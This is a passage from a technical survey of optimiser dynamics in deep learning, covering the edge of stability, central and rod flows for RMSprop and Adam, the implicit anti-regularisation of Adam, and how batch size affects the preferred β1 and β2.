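When every batch is the whole training set, the gradient has no noise, and the stochastic equations for RMSprop and Adam reduce to the smooth flows given earlier for the η limit. On a quadratic with separate coordinates, each coordinate of RMSprop's flow approaches its minimum without crossing it. In full-batch training of real networks, however, the parameters jump back and forth across a narrow valley for most of a run. The gradients on the valley walls enter v and give the preconditioner information about curvature that does not depend on noise.

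### Steps too long for the curvature

Gradient descent on a quadratic diverges once the curvature exceeds 2/η, because each step then overshoots the minimum by more than the last. With η = 0.01 the threshold is 200, and at a curvature of 210, only 5% higher, the distance from the minimum grows 117-fold in 50 steps.

Jeremy Cohen and coauthors observed in 2021 that when a neural network is trained with full-batch gradient descent, the sharpness S, the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, tends to rise until it reaches 2/η and then hovers there. (S stood for a covariance in the stochastic equations; from here on it is the sharpness.) The loss then goes up and down from step to step but falls over longer periods, and training does not diverge. Cohen and coauthors called this regime the edge of stability. Why the sharpness rises remains unexplained.

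All of this is consistent with the limit theorems. If the curvature is bounded and η goes to zero, 2/η eventually exceeds any curvature along the path. In practice η is fixed and the curvature rises to the threshold. *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (Cohen, Damian and colleagues, 2024) concludes that the stochastic equations cannot be accurate at every setting, since without noise they reduce to a smooth flow. Below the threshold, a standard correction for finite steps improved their accuracy only slightly, and at the threshold it failed.

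### The threshold for RMSprop and Adam

With a fixed preconditioner P, the same calculation applies to P⁻¹H instead of H. The largest eigenvalue of P⁻¹H is the preconditioned sharpness, and RMSprop with P held fixed becomes unstable when it exceeds 2/η.

Momentum raises the threshold. Suppose that the parameters alternate between x and −x along a direction with preconditioned curvature λ. The gradient alternates too, so most of it cancels in the momentum average, which keeps only (1 − β1)/(1 + β1) of its size. Each step must cover a distance of 2x, so

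ηλx (1 − β1)/(1 + β1) = 2x

λ = 2(1 + β1) / ((1 − β1)η)

For β1 = 0.9, the average keeps a nineteenth of the gradient and the threshold is 38/η.

Adam's P changes during training, so it was unclear whether this threshold would matter. Cohen, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive Gradient Methods at the Edge of Stability*, trained a fully connected network on CIFAR-10 with full-batch Adam, varying η, β1 and β2. In each case the preconditioned sharpness rose to the threshold for a fixed P and stayed close to it, even at β2 = 0.9, where P changes fastest. They found the same for convolutional and residual networks and for eight other adaptive optimisers or variants, including RMSprop and AdamW. At extremely small learning rates, however, Adam's preconditioned sharpness sometimes levelled off below the threshold.

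RMSprop reaches the edge even on a quadratic, where gradient descent with a small enough η never would. As the gradient shrinks, so does v, and the effective step size η/√v grows until it is too large for stability. With one coordinate of curvature h and a negligible ε, the parameter can cycle between η/2 and −η/2. The gradient at both points has size hη/2, so √v = hη/2 and every step has length η, which is the distance between the two points. Small deviations from this cycle spiral inwards, shrinking by a factor of about √β2 per step.

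In the earlier example, L = ½(100x² + y²) with η = 0.1, both coordinates can therefore end up alternating between 0.05 and −0.05. At the start of training, √v depended on curvature times distance from the minimum. Now the distances are equal, so √v is proportional to curvature. It is 5 in x and 0.05 in y, which makes the effective step sizes 0.02 and 2, or 2/h for a coordinate with curvature h.

Fong and Yang (2026), in *Adam at the Edge of Stability*, prove that this feedback works when the loss curves in only one direction. Without momentum, and with a small enough ε, the preconditioned curvature can stay any fixed margin above or below the threshold for only a bounded number of steps. With Adam's default settings, they prove that the preconditioned curvature must return whenever it is below about 99.5% of the threshold. From above, it can fail to return for certain combinations of position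 and momentum, but the oscillation shrinks in those cases anyway. Their result for Adam also requires β2 to exceed β1², since otherwise there can be four-step cycles that stay below the threshold.

### What gives way, the curvature or the preconditioner

Gradient descent at the edge of stability cannot stay long in regions of higher curvature. Adam can, because it can also regain stability by adapting its preconditioner. Cohen, Ghorbani and colleagues examined this over stretches of 200 steps. At a small learning rate, crossing the stability threshold set off a growing oscillation. The resulting large gradients raised v, and the larger denominators brought the preconditioned sharpness back down, while the raw sharpness kept rising throughout. At a larger learning rate, the curvature itself fell.

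The settings that favour adaptation of P also lead to sharper solutions. In a wide residual network trained on CIFAR-100 to a fixed training loss, Adam ended at higher raw sharpness when η or β2 was smaller. Adam also found much sharper solutions than gradient descent with momentum when both took the same number of steps to reach that loss. However, momentum with a small learning rate can still find a sharper solution than Adam with a large one.

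### Averaging over the oscillation

The details of the oscillation are often chaotic, but its average effect is tractable. Cohen, Damian and colleagues derive a differential equation, the central flow, for the path that remains after averaging out the jumps. The derivation is easiest for scalar RMSprop, which has a single v for the whole gradient:

v ← β2 v + (1 − β2) |∇L|²

θ ← θ − (η/√v) ∇L

Suppose that only one direction is unstable. Let θ now stand for the average position, x for the displacement from it along the sharpest direction, and e for the unit vector in that direction. Expanding the gradient one order further than usual gives

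∇L(θ + xe) ≈ ∇L(θ) + xSe + ½x²∇S(θ)

The middle term changes sign with x and produces the oscillation. The last term has the same sign on both sides of the valley, so steps from either side also move towards lower sharpness. Now average over many steps, writing q for the average of x². Since x averages to zero, the average gradient is ∇L + ½q∇S, and the average squared length of the gradient is approximately |∇L|² + S²q. With one unit of time per step, the flow is therefore

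dθ/dt = −(η/√v)(∇L + ½q∇S)

dv/dt = ((1 − β2)/β2)(|∇L|² + S²q − v)

The factor 1/β2 is a correction that matters only for small β2.

The size of the oscillation, q, is still unknown. To find it, Cohen, Damian and colleagues use the observation that training stays at the threshold. There ηS/√v = 2, which means v = η²S²/4, and for this to remain true both sides must change at the same rate:

dv/dt = ½η²S dS/dt

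By the chain rule, dS/dt is the product of ∇S with dθ/dt, or −(2/S)(∇S·∇L + ½q|∇S|²). Substituting both rates leaves a linear equation for q. Its solution is

q = [β2 r + (1 − β2)(S²/4 − |∇L|²/η²)] / [½β2|∇S|² + (1 − β2)S²/η²]

where r = −∇S·∇L measures how strongly descent on the loss raises the sharpness. If q would be negative, training leaves the edge and follows the smooth flow again.

Training can regain stability by lowering the sharpness, which gives the first term in the denominator, or by raising v, which gives the second. A smaller η or β2 makes the second term relatively larger. This is consistent with the sharper solutions that Cohen, Ghorbani and colleagues found at those settings, although their experiments used Adam.

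Since η/√v = 2/S at the threshold, v drops out of the equation for θ:

dθ/dt = −(2/S)(∇L + ½q∇S)

The effective step size is 2/S, the largest stable step size for gradient descent at the current position. Scalar RMSprop reaches this step size without computing any second derivatives. At a given sharpness, the effective step size does not depend on the learning rate η, because doubling η makes v four times larger and leaves η/√v unchanged. However, η does affect q, and therefore the pull towards lower sharpness. For β2 = 0 and a small average gradient, q is about η²/4, and the flow descends the loss plus a penalty of η²S/8.

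A larger η can therefore slow training at first, because part of each step goes into reducing curvature. Later it usually speeds training up, because lower sharpness permits longer steps. To check this, Cohen, Damian and colleagues ran a flow with the same 2/S step size but without the penalty. It drifted into sharper regions, where its steps were shorter, and eventually trained more slowly than scalar RMSprop.

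When several directions are unstable, a covariance matrix C replaces q. Three conditions together determine C: no eigenvalue may rise above the threshold, only directions at the threshold may oscillate, and C must be a valid covariance matrix.

### The preconditioner that RMSprop settles on

Ordinary RMSprop has a separate vᵢ for each coordinate. In the oscillating directions, multiplying by H has the same effect as multiplying by 2P/η. With a negligible ε, the oscillation therefore adds 4vᵢCᵢᵢ/η² to the average squared gradient in coordinate i, and vᵢ stops changing when

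Cᵢᵢ = (η²/4)(1 − (∇ᵢL)²/vᵢ)

A coordinate with a small average gradient thus moves back and forth by about η/2, whatever its curvature, as in the one-dimensional cycle.

Many different values of v could keep training stable at the same θ, so in principle the history of v matters. In the experiments, though, v came close to its stationary value for the current θ some time after training reached the edge, and then followed that value as θ moved. Cohen, Damian and colleagues prove that there is only one such value and that it solves an optimisation problem. In terms of the effective step sizes sᵢ = η/√vᵢ, the problem is to minimise

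Σᵢ 1/sᵢ + (1/η²) Σᵢ sᵢ(∇ᵢL)²

while keeping every eigenvalue of the matrix diag(2/sᵢ) − H at zero or above. This condition is the stability threshold. Minimising the first sum makes the steps as long as stability allows, in the sense of the largest harmonic mean. The second sum is the rate at which the loss falls, so minimising it slows training down.

If H is diagonal, the coordinates separate and sᵢ is the smaller of η/|∇ᵢL| and 2/Hᵢᵢ. The first is the step size of sign descent. On a diagonal quadratic, the second is smaller only when parameter i is within η/2 of its value at the minimum, where there is little progress left to make. The result is more useful when sharp directions involve many parameters, because a parameter can then oscillate along a sharp direction while moving steadily along a shallow one.

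With two parameters and a negligible second sum, which is the limit of large η, the solution for a convex quadratic is

sᵢ = 2 / (Hᵢᵢ + |H₁₂|)

For H = diag(100, 1), RMSprop's step sizes are 0.02 and 2. After a rotation by 45 degrees, H has 50.5 on the diagonal and 49.5 off it, and both step sizes are 0.02. The largest stable step size for gradient descent is also 0.02, so RMSprop no longer has an advantage. In the solvable models, adaptation to noise depended on the axes in a similar way but was weaker. When the noise followed the curvature, P was proportional to the square root of the curvature, whereas under oscillation with aligned axes it is proportional to the curvature itself.

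Cohen, Damian and colleagues call RMSprop implicitly a second-order method for this reason. Kunstner and colleagues showed that squared gradients can be a poor estimate of curvature, but the two claims are compatible, because the oscillation makes squared gradients informative. The estimate still has defects. At points along RMSprop's path, the stationary preconditioner usually lowered the loss faster than gradient descent at its largest stable step size, but sometimes it did not, particularly when η was small. A version without the second sum did better than the actual preconditioner.

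RMSprop also has a pull towards lower curvature. For large η and small β2, the central flow approximately descends

L + (η²/4) Σᵢ 1/sᵢ

using the step sizes without the second sum. In the example, the sum of inverse step sizes is 50.5 with the standard axes and 100 after the rotation, even though the eigenvalues of H are the same. In this limit, then, the pull is towards curvature that is low and also lines up with individual parameters. With the second sum included, the effect is harder to describe, but switching off the curvature penalty again led the flow into sharper regions and slowed it down.

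### How well the central flow predicts training

The derivation of the central flow is informal, so the evidence for it is experimental. Cohen, Damian and colleagues ran each optimiser and its flow from the same starting point on six architectures: a convolutional network, a residual network, a vision transformer, an LSTM, a sequence transformer and Mamba. They trained the image models on part of CIFAR-10 and the sequence models on a sorting task. For both kinds of model, they used squared error in some runs and cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, in others.

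The flow generally stayed close to the optimiser's parameters and predictions, and it also predicted the smoothed loss curve and the size of the oscillations. The smooth flow took a different path. These are demanding tests because the flow has no fitted constants and an early error could grow over thousands of steps.

The accuracy fell in several circumstances:

| Circumstance | Effect on the central flow |
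|---|---|
| Large η | The optimiser moves away from the flow, and can even diverge when the flow does not |
| Curvature that changes too quickly for the third-order expansion | The flow gives the wrong oscillation size, and the error accumulates |
| ReLU or max pooling | The flow becomes less accurate, because the loss is not smooth |
| Very large spikes in the gradient | The optimiser can jump to a different path |

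Poor third-order expansions and large spikes were more common with cross-entropy than with squared error, and the paper does not explain why. The RMSprop flow was somewhat less accurate than the gradient descent flow, and Cohen, Damian and colleagues expect it to fail as β2 approaches zero. All the networks were small because simulating the flows requires third derivatives.

Fong and Yang report that in some of their full-batch runs, especially without momentum, the preconditioned sharpness stayed well above the threshold, which cannot happen under the central flow. This can occur, for example, when a coordinate has no gradient. Its v decays towards zero, so its preconditioned curvature becomes very large, but the parameter does not move and training remains stable.

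They propose measuring curvature along the preconditioned gradient instead. This active curvature is an average of the eigenvalues of the preconditioned Hessian, weighted by how much of the gradient lies in each direction. Active curvature stayed near the threshold in a range of networks even when the preconditioned sharpness did not. It also has an exact justification for RMSprop, since the loss rises exactly when the active curvature, averaged over the actual step, exceeds 2/η.

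The same analysis predicts that consecutive gradients will point in nearly opposite directions. Fong and Yang found long stretches where this happened in many networks, including GPT-2 medium trained on 64 fixed sequences. The loss could still fall smoothly during these stretches. The loss at the midpoint of two consecutive positions was usually lower than at either one, as expected if most of the movement is across the valley.

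### Rod flows and central flows for Adam

The original central flows did not cover momentum. Regis and Chewi derive one for Adam, along with a related model called a rod flow. A rod flow treats two consecutive positions as the ends of a rod and follows its midpoint θ and half its length and direction, δ. Let ḡ be the average of the gradients at the two ends and Δg half their difference. With one unit of time per step, RMSprop's rod flow is

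dθ/dt = −ηP⁻¹ḡ

dδ/dt = ηP⁻¹Δg − 2δ

dv/dt = (1 − β2)(ḡ² + (Δg)² − v)

For a short rod, Δg is approximately Hδ, so the rod lengthens in directions where the preconditioned curvature exceeds 2/η and shrinks in the others. Adam's version also tracks the average and half-difference of m.

Building on work by Berthier, Regis and Chewi explain how the two kinds of flow are related by distinguishing three time scales. On the fastest, the parameters switch sides at each step. On the intermediate one, the oscillation grows and shrinks. On the slowest, the centre of the oscillation drifts. A rod flow averages out only the switching, while a central flow also averages out the growth and shrinkage.

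On the intermediate scale, gradient descent with one sharp direction behaves like a predator-prey system. Excess sharpness makes the oscillation grow, a large oscillation reduces the sharpness, and the oscillation then shrinks until the sharpness recovers. Averaged over a cycle, the squared size of the oscillation is 2r/|∇S|², the same as q in the central flow at β2 = 1. With two sharp directions, the direction of oscillation swings between them. Regis and Chewi averaged this motion over 250 steps and obtained nearly the same covariance matrix as the central flow.

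The central flow for Adam, again with one unit of time per step, is

dθ/dt = −ηP⁻¹(β1 m + (1 − β1)G)

dm/dt = (1 − β1)(G − m)

dv/dt = (1 − β2)((∇L)² + diag(HCH) − v)

where G = ∇L + ½∇⟨H, C⟩ is the gradient of the loss plus the curvature penalty, and ⟨H, C⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries of H and C, with C held fixed in the differentiation. The conditions that determine C are as before, with the threshold 2(1 + β1)/((1 − β1)η). AdamW's weight decay w multiplies this threshold by 1 − ηw/2. For η = 0.001 and w = 0.1 that lowers it by only 0.005%.

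Regis and Chewi tested both flows on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images with squared error, using β1 = 0.9, β2 = 0.999 and bias correction. They started the flows shortly before training reached the edge.

| Network | Parameters | η | Distance from Adam's path, compared with the smooth flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 156,710 | 0.00001 | 20 to 30 times smaller |
| Convolutional | 30,634 | 0.00005 | about 6 times smaller |
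| Vision transformer | 153,322 | 0.00001 | 20 to 30 times smaller |

The preconditioned sharpness stayed close to 38/η in all three. The central flow was only 10% to 40% further from Adam than the rod flow was, so averaging over the intermediate scale reduced accuracy only slightly. Both flows also followed AdamW on the fully connected network.

The new flow clearly improves on *A Rod Flow Model for Adam at the Edge of Stability*, whose flow could not follow training through the transition to the edge and worked only up to β1 = 0.8 on the fully connected network. Regis and Chewi suspect that the earlier flow's rod included the steady drift as well as the oscillation, and that the drift became too large with strong momentum. Below the threshold, the rod shrinks towards zero, but in gradient descent rounding error keeps the oscillation at around 10⁻⁸, from which it recovers sooner. The new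 flow therefore needs an artificial minimum rod length to get the timing right.

The learning rates in these tests were 20 to 100 times smaller than Adam's default of 0.001, and the central flow loses accuracy as η grows. More sharp directions also make prediction harder. For gradient descent, the error rose about tenfold when a second eigenvalue reached the threshold, then doubled when a third did. No one has yet proved that either kind of flow stays close to the algorithm.

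### Mini-batches and generalisation

Mini-batch measurements suggest that the threshold still matters, particularly for large batches. Cohen, Ghorbani and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet with Adam at three batch sizes. With the largest, the preconditioned sharpness came close to the threshold of 38/η, and with smaller batches it stayed lower. They also trained translation transformers while gradually raising η over 40,000 steps. The preconditioned sharpness rose to the threshold, or just below it with the smaller batch, and then fell as the increasing η lowered the threshold.

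Noise may lower the preconditioned sharpness partly by raising v, since a larger P makes the same curvature less destabilizing. In the solvable model with λ = 100, σ = 10 and η = 0.001, the preconditioned curvature was 10, while the thresholds are 2,000 for RMSprop and 38,000 for Adam. That model is far from the edge of stability, and its P depends on noise alone. The central flow describes the opposite extreme, where oscillation determines P. Training with moderately large batches may combine noise and oscillation, and neither the stochastic equations nor the central flow was built for that case.

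Extending the theory to mini-batch training is difficult because, with random batches, the parameters may not oscillate around a single smooth path. Cohen, Damian and colleagues suggest that an equation might still predict the loss curve or the network's outputs. They also note that optimisers reduce curvature more strongly with mini-batches than with full batches.

They chose not to study generalisation, on the grounds that the best test performance usually requires small batches. Cohen, Ghorbani and colleagues do report that their wide residual networks generalised better with a higher η or β2, which also led to less sharp solutions. Lower sharpness may therefore help generalisation, but changing η or β2 alters the whole path of training, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of sharpness.

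## Small corrections for finite steps: the loss that Adam appears to minimise

The central flow describes training whose steps are long enough to make the parameters oscillate. Shorter steps produce a smooth path that still differs slightly from gradient flow, in a consistent direction. Backward error analysis, a technique from numerical integration, gives a different flow that follows the discrete steps more closely. For gradient descent, this is a gradient flow on the original loss plus one extra term. Researchers interpret that term as a bias created by the finite steps.

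### Gradient descent on a parabola

As noted earlier, a step of gradient descent on L = ½hθ² multiplies θ by 1 − ηh, where gradient flow multiplies it by e^(−ηh). To agree exactly, the flow would need the exponent

ln(1 − ηh) = −ηh − (ηh)²/2 − (ηh)³/3 − …

Gradient flow has only the first term. Keeping the second term as well amounts to raising the curvature from h to h(1 + ηh/2). The table compares the three for h = 1, starting at θ = 1 and running for one unit of time.

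| η | Steps | Gradient descent | Gradient flow | Corrected flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.3487 | 0.3679 | 0.3499 |
| 0.05 | 20 | 0.3585 | 0.3679 | 0.3588 |

Halving η halves the error of gradient flow and cuts the error of the corrected flow to a quarter.

The same matching works for any smooth loss. Suppose that the flow is dθ/dt = −∇L + ηf, with f unknown. Along gradient flow the velocity −∇L itself changes at the rate H∇L, so after a time η the flow has moved by

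−η∇L + η²f + ½η²H∇L

plus smaller terms. A gradient descent step is −η∇L alone, so f must be −½H∇L. This is the gradient of −¼|∇L|², and the corrected flow therefore descends

L + (η/4)|∇L|²

*Implicit Gradient Regularization* (2020) derived this modified loss and interpreted the extra term as a penalty on steep regions. More correction terms can be added to the flow, and with n of them the error after one step is of order η^(n+2), according to *On a continuous time model of gradient descent dynamics and instability* (2023).

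The penalty is zero wherever the gradient is zero, so with small steps it creates no new minima and does not favour one point of zero loss over another. It can only change the path that training takes, and therefore where training ends. *On the Origin of Implicit Regularization in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2021) extends the analysis to mini-batches by averaging over the order of the batches in an epoch. The penalty then contains the average squared length of the batch gradients, which is zero only where every batch has zero gradient.

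Momentum makes the penalty much larger. With m as defined for Adam but no division by √v, the modified loss is

L + (η/4) · (1 + β1)/(1 − β1) · |∇L|²

When β1 = 0.9, the factor is 19 and the resulting coefficient is 4.75η. The finite step contributes 0.25η of this, and the memory of old gradients contributes 4.5η.

### The correction for Adam and RMSprop

Cattaneo, Klusowski and Shigida (2023), in *On the Implicit Bias of Adam*, carried out this analysis for Adam and RMSprop. They keep β1 and β2 fixed as η shrinks, so their starting point is the sign flow of Ma and colleagues. They also put the stabiliser inside the square root, dividing by √(v + ε), which means that the relevant comparison is between a gradient and √ε. For full-batch training, once the bias correction has faded, their flow is

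dθᵢ/dt = −(∇ᵢL + cᵢ) / √((∇ᵢL)² + ε)

cᵢ = (η/2) [ (1 + β1)/(1 − β1) − (1 + β2)/(1 − β2) + (1 + β2)/(1 − β2) · ε/((∇ᵢL)² + ε) ] ∇ᵢN

N = Σⱼ √((∇ⱼL)² + ε)

N is a smoothed version of the one-norm of the gradient, the sum of the absolute values of its entries. If every gradient entry is much larger than √ε, the last term in the bracket disappears and Adam behaves as if it were descending

L + (η/2) [ (1 + β1)/(1 − β1) − (1 + β2)/(1 − β2) ] ‖∇L‖₁

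while still dividing by the size of the original gradient. At β1 = 0.9 and β2 = 0.999 the bracket is 19 − 1,999 = −1,980, so the coefficient is −990η. The minus sign means that Adam's correction favours steep regions, and Cattaneo and colleagues call the effect anti-regularisation. RMSprop is the case β1 = 0, with a coefficient of −9η at β2 = 0.9.

If every gradient entry is much smaller than √ε, the two β2 terms cancel. Adam is then gradient descent with momentum and a learning rate of η/√ε, and it penalises the squared length of the gradient as usual. At the default settings, the bracket for a coordinate turns positive only when its gradient falls below about a tenth of √ε. With ε = 10⁻⁸ inside the root, this sign change happens at gradients of about 10⁻⁵. If the same ε is outside the root, as in Kingma and Ba's algorithm, v has to be far smaller before ε has any influence.

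The one-norm of the gradient is related to sharpness because, if every parameter may move by at most r, the loss can rise by r‖∇L‖₁ to first order. But it measures slope rather than curvature, which the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian measures, so it is zero at any minimum, however sharp.

### Why a longer memory for squares reverses the effect

When ε is negligible, each parameter moves by about η per step, in the direction opposite to the sign of its gradient. Let s be the vector of these signs. The position a steps ago was about θ + aηs, and the gradient there was

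∇L + aηHs

The product Hs is also the gradient of the one-norm, so write Dᵢ for its i-th entry. The gradients in m have an average age of β1/(1 − β1) = 9 steps, and the squared gradients in v have an average age of β2/(1 − β2) = 999 steps. To first order,

mᵢ ≈ ∇ᵢL + 9ηDᵢ

√vᵢ ≈ |∇ᵢL| + 999ηsᵢDᵢ

mᵢ/√vᵢ ≈ (∇ᵢL − 990ηDᵢ) / |∇ᵢL|

When the gradient in a coordinate is shrinking, momentum still contains older, larger values, which lengthen the step, but v contains much older and larger ones, which shorten it by more. Adam therefore shortens its steps most in the coordinates whose gradients are shrinking fastest. This correction comes entirely from the memory of past gradients. The finite step contributes nothing, because a sign step has the same length wherever it starts. With β1 = β2, the effects of momentum and v cancel.

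At η = 0.001, a correction of 990η is 0.99, which is not small. On the parabola L = ½hθ², the corrected flow moves at speed 1 − 0.99/|θ|. The speed is 0.90 at a distance of 10 from the minimum, where the correction is still small, but it falls to zero at a distance of 0.99, and closer in the flow would move uphill. RMSprop without momentum never does this, because its step always has the opposite sign to the gradient. The expansion is valid only if the gradient changes little over the memory of v, which is about 1,000 steps. At this η, 1,000 full-length steps move a parameter by 1, so the condition fails near the minimum. The η-limit equations avoid the problem by keeping v as a separate variable, but they do not yield a modified loss.

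Cattaneo and colleagues illustrate the correction on the loss

L = ½(3/2 − 2θ₁θ₂)²

This loss is zero wherever θ₁θ₂ = ¾. There, the Hessian's largest eigenvalue is 4(θ₁² + θ₂²), which is lowest, at 6, where θ₁ = θ₂. Training starts at (2.8, 3.5). The sign flow lowers both parameters at the same speed and ends at (0.58, 1.28), where the sharpness is 8.0. The lag in v widens the gap between the parameters, which leads to a sharper minimum. This happens because the gradient along θ₂ is proportional to θ₁, which is smaller and so loses a larger share of its value. The v for θ₂ is then more out of date, and θ₂ slows down more. In simulations by Cattaneo and colleagues, raising β2 moved Adam's path towards a larger one-norm and raising β1 moved it towards a smaller one, as predicted. Raising η moved it towards a larger one-norm when β2 exceeded β1.

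Gradient flow from the same start ends at (0.35, 2.13), with a sharpness of 18.6. So the sign flow reaches a much flatter minimum than gradient flow in this example, and the correction makes Adam's minimum sharper only relative to the sign flow's. Cattaneo and colleagues suggest that anti-regularisation may partly explain reports that adaptive methods generalise worse than SGD. The sign of the correction alone cannot establish this, because Adam and SGD already differ in their leading terms.

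### Memory in other algorithms

Cattaneo and Shigida (2025), in *How Memory in Optimization Algorithms Implicitly Modifies the Loss*, generalise the lag calculation to any update that depends smoothly on past positions, provided the dependence fades fast enough. They replace every past position with the current one, then add a correction for each, equal to the update's sensitivity to that past position times the distance travelled since. The resulting memoryless algorithm stays within Cη² of the original for T/η steps. *Modified Loss of Momentum Gradient Descent* (2025) examines the modified loss for heavy-ball momentum in more detail.

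For AdamW with negligible ε, the method gives the same one-norm coefficient as before. Weight decay adds a smaller term that depends on β1 and β2 in the same way, because decay also moves the parameters between when a gradient enters the averages and when it is used.

Cattaneo and Shigida contrast AdamW with Lion, an optimiser that takes the sign of a mixture of momentum and the current gradient. A slightly outdated gradient usually has the same sign as the current one, so Lion's memory correction is almost zero. They suggest that this partly explains why Lion generalises better on some tasks. They did not test this explanation, and by the same reasoning Adam with β1 = β2 would have the same advantage.

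### Full-batch tests, and where the method stops

Cattaneo and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 with full-batch Adam for at least 2,000 to 3,000 epochs. They recorded the best test accuracy and the peak of N after the initial phase.

| Change | Predicted effect on N | Measured N | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise β2, with β1 = 0.99 | rises | rose | fell |
| Raise β1, with β2 = 0.999 | falls | fell | rose |

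The first row averages five random starts, and the second averages three. Small convolutional networks and vision transformers gave similar results. In these experiments, both the gradient norm and the test accuracy changed as predicted.

It is less clear whether the correction caused those movements. The theorem bounds the distance between Adam and the corrected flow by Cη² for T/η steps, assuming the loss has bounded derivatives up to fourth order. The constant C grows without limit as ε goes to zero. The two paths stayed close when Cattaneo and colleagues compared them directly on a network with about 100,000 parameters, but the comparison covered only 100 full-batch steps, with β2 = 0.95. For the image experiments, they chose values of β1 and β2 that were not too far apart, to limit large loss spikes. Those runs were still in what Ma and colleagues call the oscillation regime, where the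 loss has small, fast oscillations.

Like gradient flow, the corrected flow cannot reproduce oscillation. On the parabola with ηh = 2.1, where gradient descent diverges, the corrected flow multiplies θ by 0.013 per step and appears to converge almost immediately. Adding more correction terms does not help, because the series for ln(1 − ηh) converges only when ηh is below 1. Cattaneo and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption of bounded derivatives may not hold when training at the edge of stability.

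Measurements in that regime also disagree with the formula, which predicts that raising either η or β2 will strengthen anti-regularisation when β2 exceeds β1. The wide residual networks trained by Cohen, Ghorbani and colleagues instead ended at lower sharpness and generalised better when η or β2 was higher. The two groups used different networks, data and stopping rules, and neither isolated the one-norm as the cause. Whether raising β2 increases or reduces test error in full-batch training therefore seems to depend on the setting.

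Like the η-limit theorems, this analysis covers only T/η steps, too few to capture the slow drift among solutions with almost no loss. In full-batch training, the correction has also shrunk by the time this drift occurs, because the gradient has shrunk.

### Batch size and the preferred β1 and β2

Mini-batches add noise to both m and v. In *The Effect of Mini-Batch Noise on the Implicit Bias of Adam*, Cattaneo and Shigida (2026) average the memory correction over all orderings of the data in an epoch, keeping terms up to second order in the noise. The result has the full-batch term and five noise terms. They argue that two noise terms are negligible and that a third has no consistent sign. To combine the remaining two, they assume that the ratio of noise to signal is the same in every coordinate.

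The result depends on the noise scale, which is the total variance of a single example's gradient divided by the squared length of the full gradient. Let λ be the noise scale divided by the batch size. Evaluating their formula at β1 = 0.9 gives these coefficients of the one-norm, in units of η:

| β2 | No noise | λ = 0.1 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0 | 0.8 | 8 |
| 0.95 | −10 | −7 | 18 |
| 0.999 | −990 | −791 | 999 |

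Raising β2 makes the coefficient more negative when there is little noise, but more positive when λ is above about ½, meaning batches smaller than twice the noise scale. With β2 fixed at 0.999, the preferred β1 is high for large batches and low for small ones, with the switch at λ of about 1. Cattaneo and Shigida therefore recommend the default β1 and β2 for small batches and β1 = β2 for large ones.

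The prediction for large batches follows from the lag, but the reversal is doubtful. Suppose that β2 is close to 1 and that the noise variance does not change with θ. Noise then enlarges v, which makes an outdated gradient matter less, and it slows the parameters down, so that past positions are closer. Together these effects shrink the contribution of v's lag at β2 = 0.999 from −999 to

−999 / (1 + λ)²

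To first order in λ this is −999(1 − 2λ), which changes sign at λ = ½, where the formula also reverses, but the full expression never changes sign. With momentum's contribution of 9/(1 + λ) included, the total becomes positive only for λ above 110. Cattaneo and Shigida caution that their expansion may be inaccurate for very small batches and call their predictions directional. Under these assumptions, however, even the direction depends on the terms they left out.

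Their experiments do show the preference changing with batch size. They trained Transformer-XL, a language model with about 55 million parameters, on the small WikiText-2 dataset until it overfitted, and recorded the lowest validation perplexity. An earlier version of *The Effect of Mini-Batch Noise on the Implicit Bias of Adam* lists the best β2 at β1 = 0.9, averaged over three runs, and the improvement in perplexity from tuning it:

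| Batch size | Best β2, η = 0.001 | Improvement | Best β2, η = 0.0001 | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.972 | 4.1% | 0.981 | 3.1% |
| 1,024 | 0.934 | 3.6% | 0.934 | 7.4% |
| 4,096 | 0.848 | 5.1% | 0.900 | 10.5% |
| 16,384 | 0.848 | 5.3% | 0.769 | 13.0% |

The measured noise scale was a few hundred, so the predicted reversal lies at a batch size somewhat below 1,000. The best β2 fell as batches grew, but gradually. At a batch size of 128, the formula predicts that the highest stable β2 is best, but the best value was below 0.99. At the largest batches, the best β2 was below β1, sometimes at the edge of the tested range. This fits the full-batch formula, whose coefficient turns positive when β1 exceeds β2. With β2 fixed at 0.999, β1 = 0.9 was close to optimal for small batches and values closer to β2 did better for large ones, also as predicted.

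For large batches, the earlier of the two versions suggests β1 = β2 = 0.999 and the later one suggests β1 = β2 = 0.9. Without noise, the coefficient is zero whenever β1 = β2, so the theory gives little reason to prefer either choice.

The later version adds a test with a Llama-3 model of 280 million parameters, trained on 25 billion tokens. Cattaneo and Shigida measured loss, sharpness and the one-norm on held-out text and plotted each against β2 for batches of 64 and 1,024 sequences. The trends again reversed between the two batch sizes. Because training repeated no data, the change in validation loss cannot come from overfitting.

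Raising β2 may help with small batches for a simpler reason, which is that it steadies v when gradients are noisy. Marek and colleagues also recommend a higher β2 for smaller batches, but they got there by keeping the memory of v fixed in tokens, without appealing to sharpness. Their rule would lower β2 from 0.981 to 0.86 as the batch size grows from 128 to 1,024, a larger change than the one in the table. The experiments support adjusting β2 to the batch size, but they do not show that this works because of the one-norm correction.

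## Training near zero loss: which minimum the noise selects

The corrections for finite steps fade as the gradient shrinks, but mini-batch noise can remain after the loss has levelled off. The parameters then keep moving among values with almost the same training loss, and the noise influences where they end up. Older theories treat each minimum as a separate basin and predict how long the noise takes to carry the parameters out of it. A theory from 2025 treats the minima as a connected surface, the minimiser manifold, and predicts how noise pushes the parameters along it.

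### Leaving a basin in one jump

Zhou, Feng and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Theoretically Understanding Why SGD Generalizes Better Than ADAM in Deep Learning*, model heavy-tailed gradient noise with a Lévy process Z. Their equation for SGD is

dθ = −∇L dt + η^((α−1)/α) Σ dZ

A lower tail index α makes extreme jumps more frequent, and α = 2 gives Gaussian noise. In the equation for Adam, m replaces ∇L and P⁻¹ multiplies both terms.

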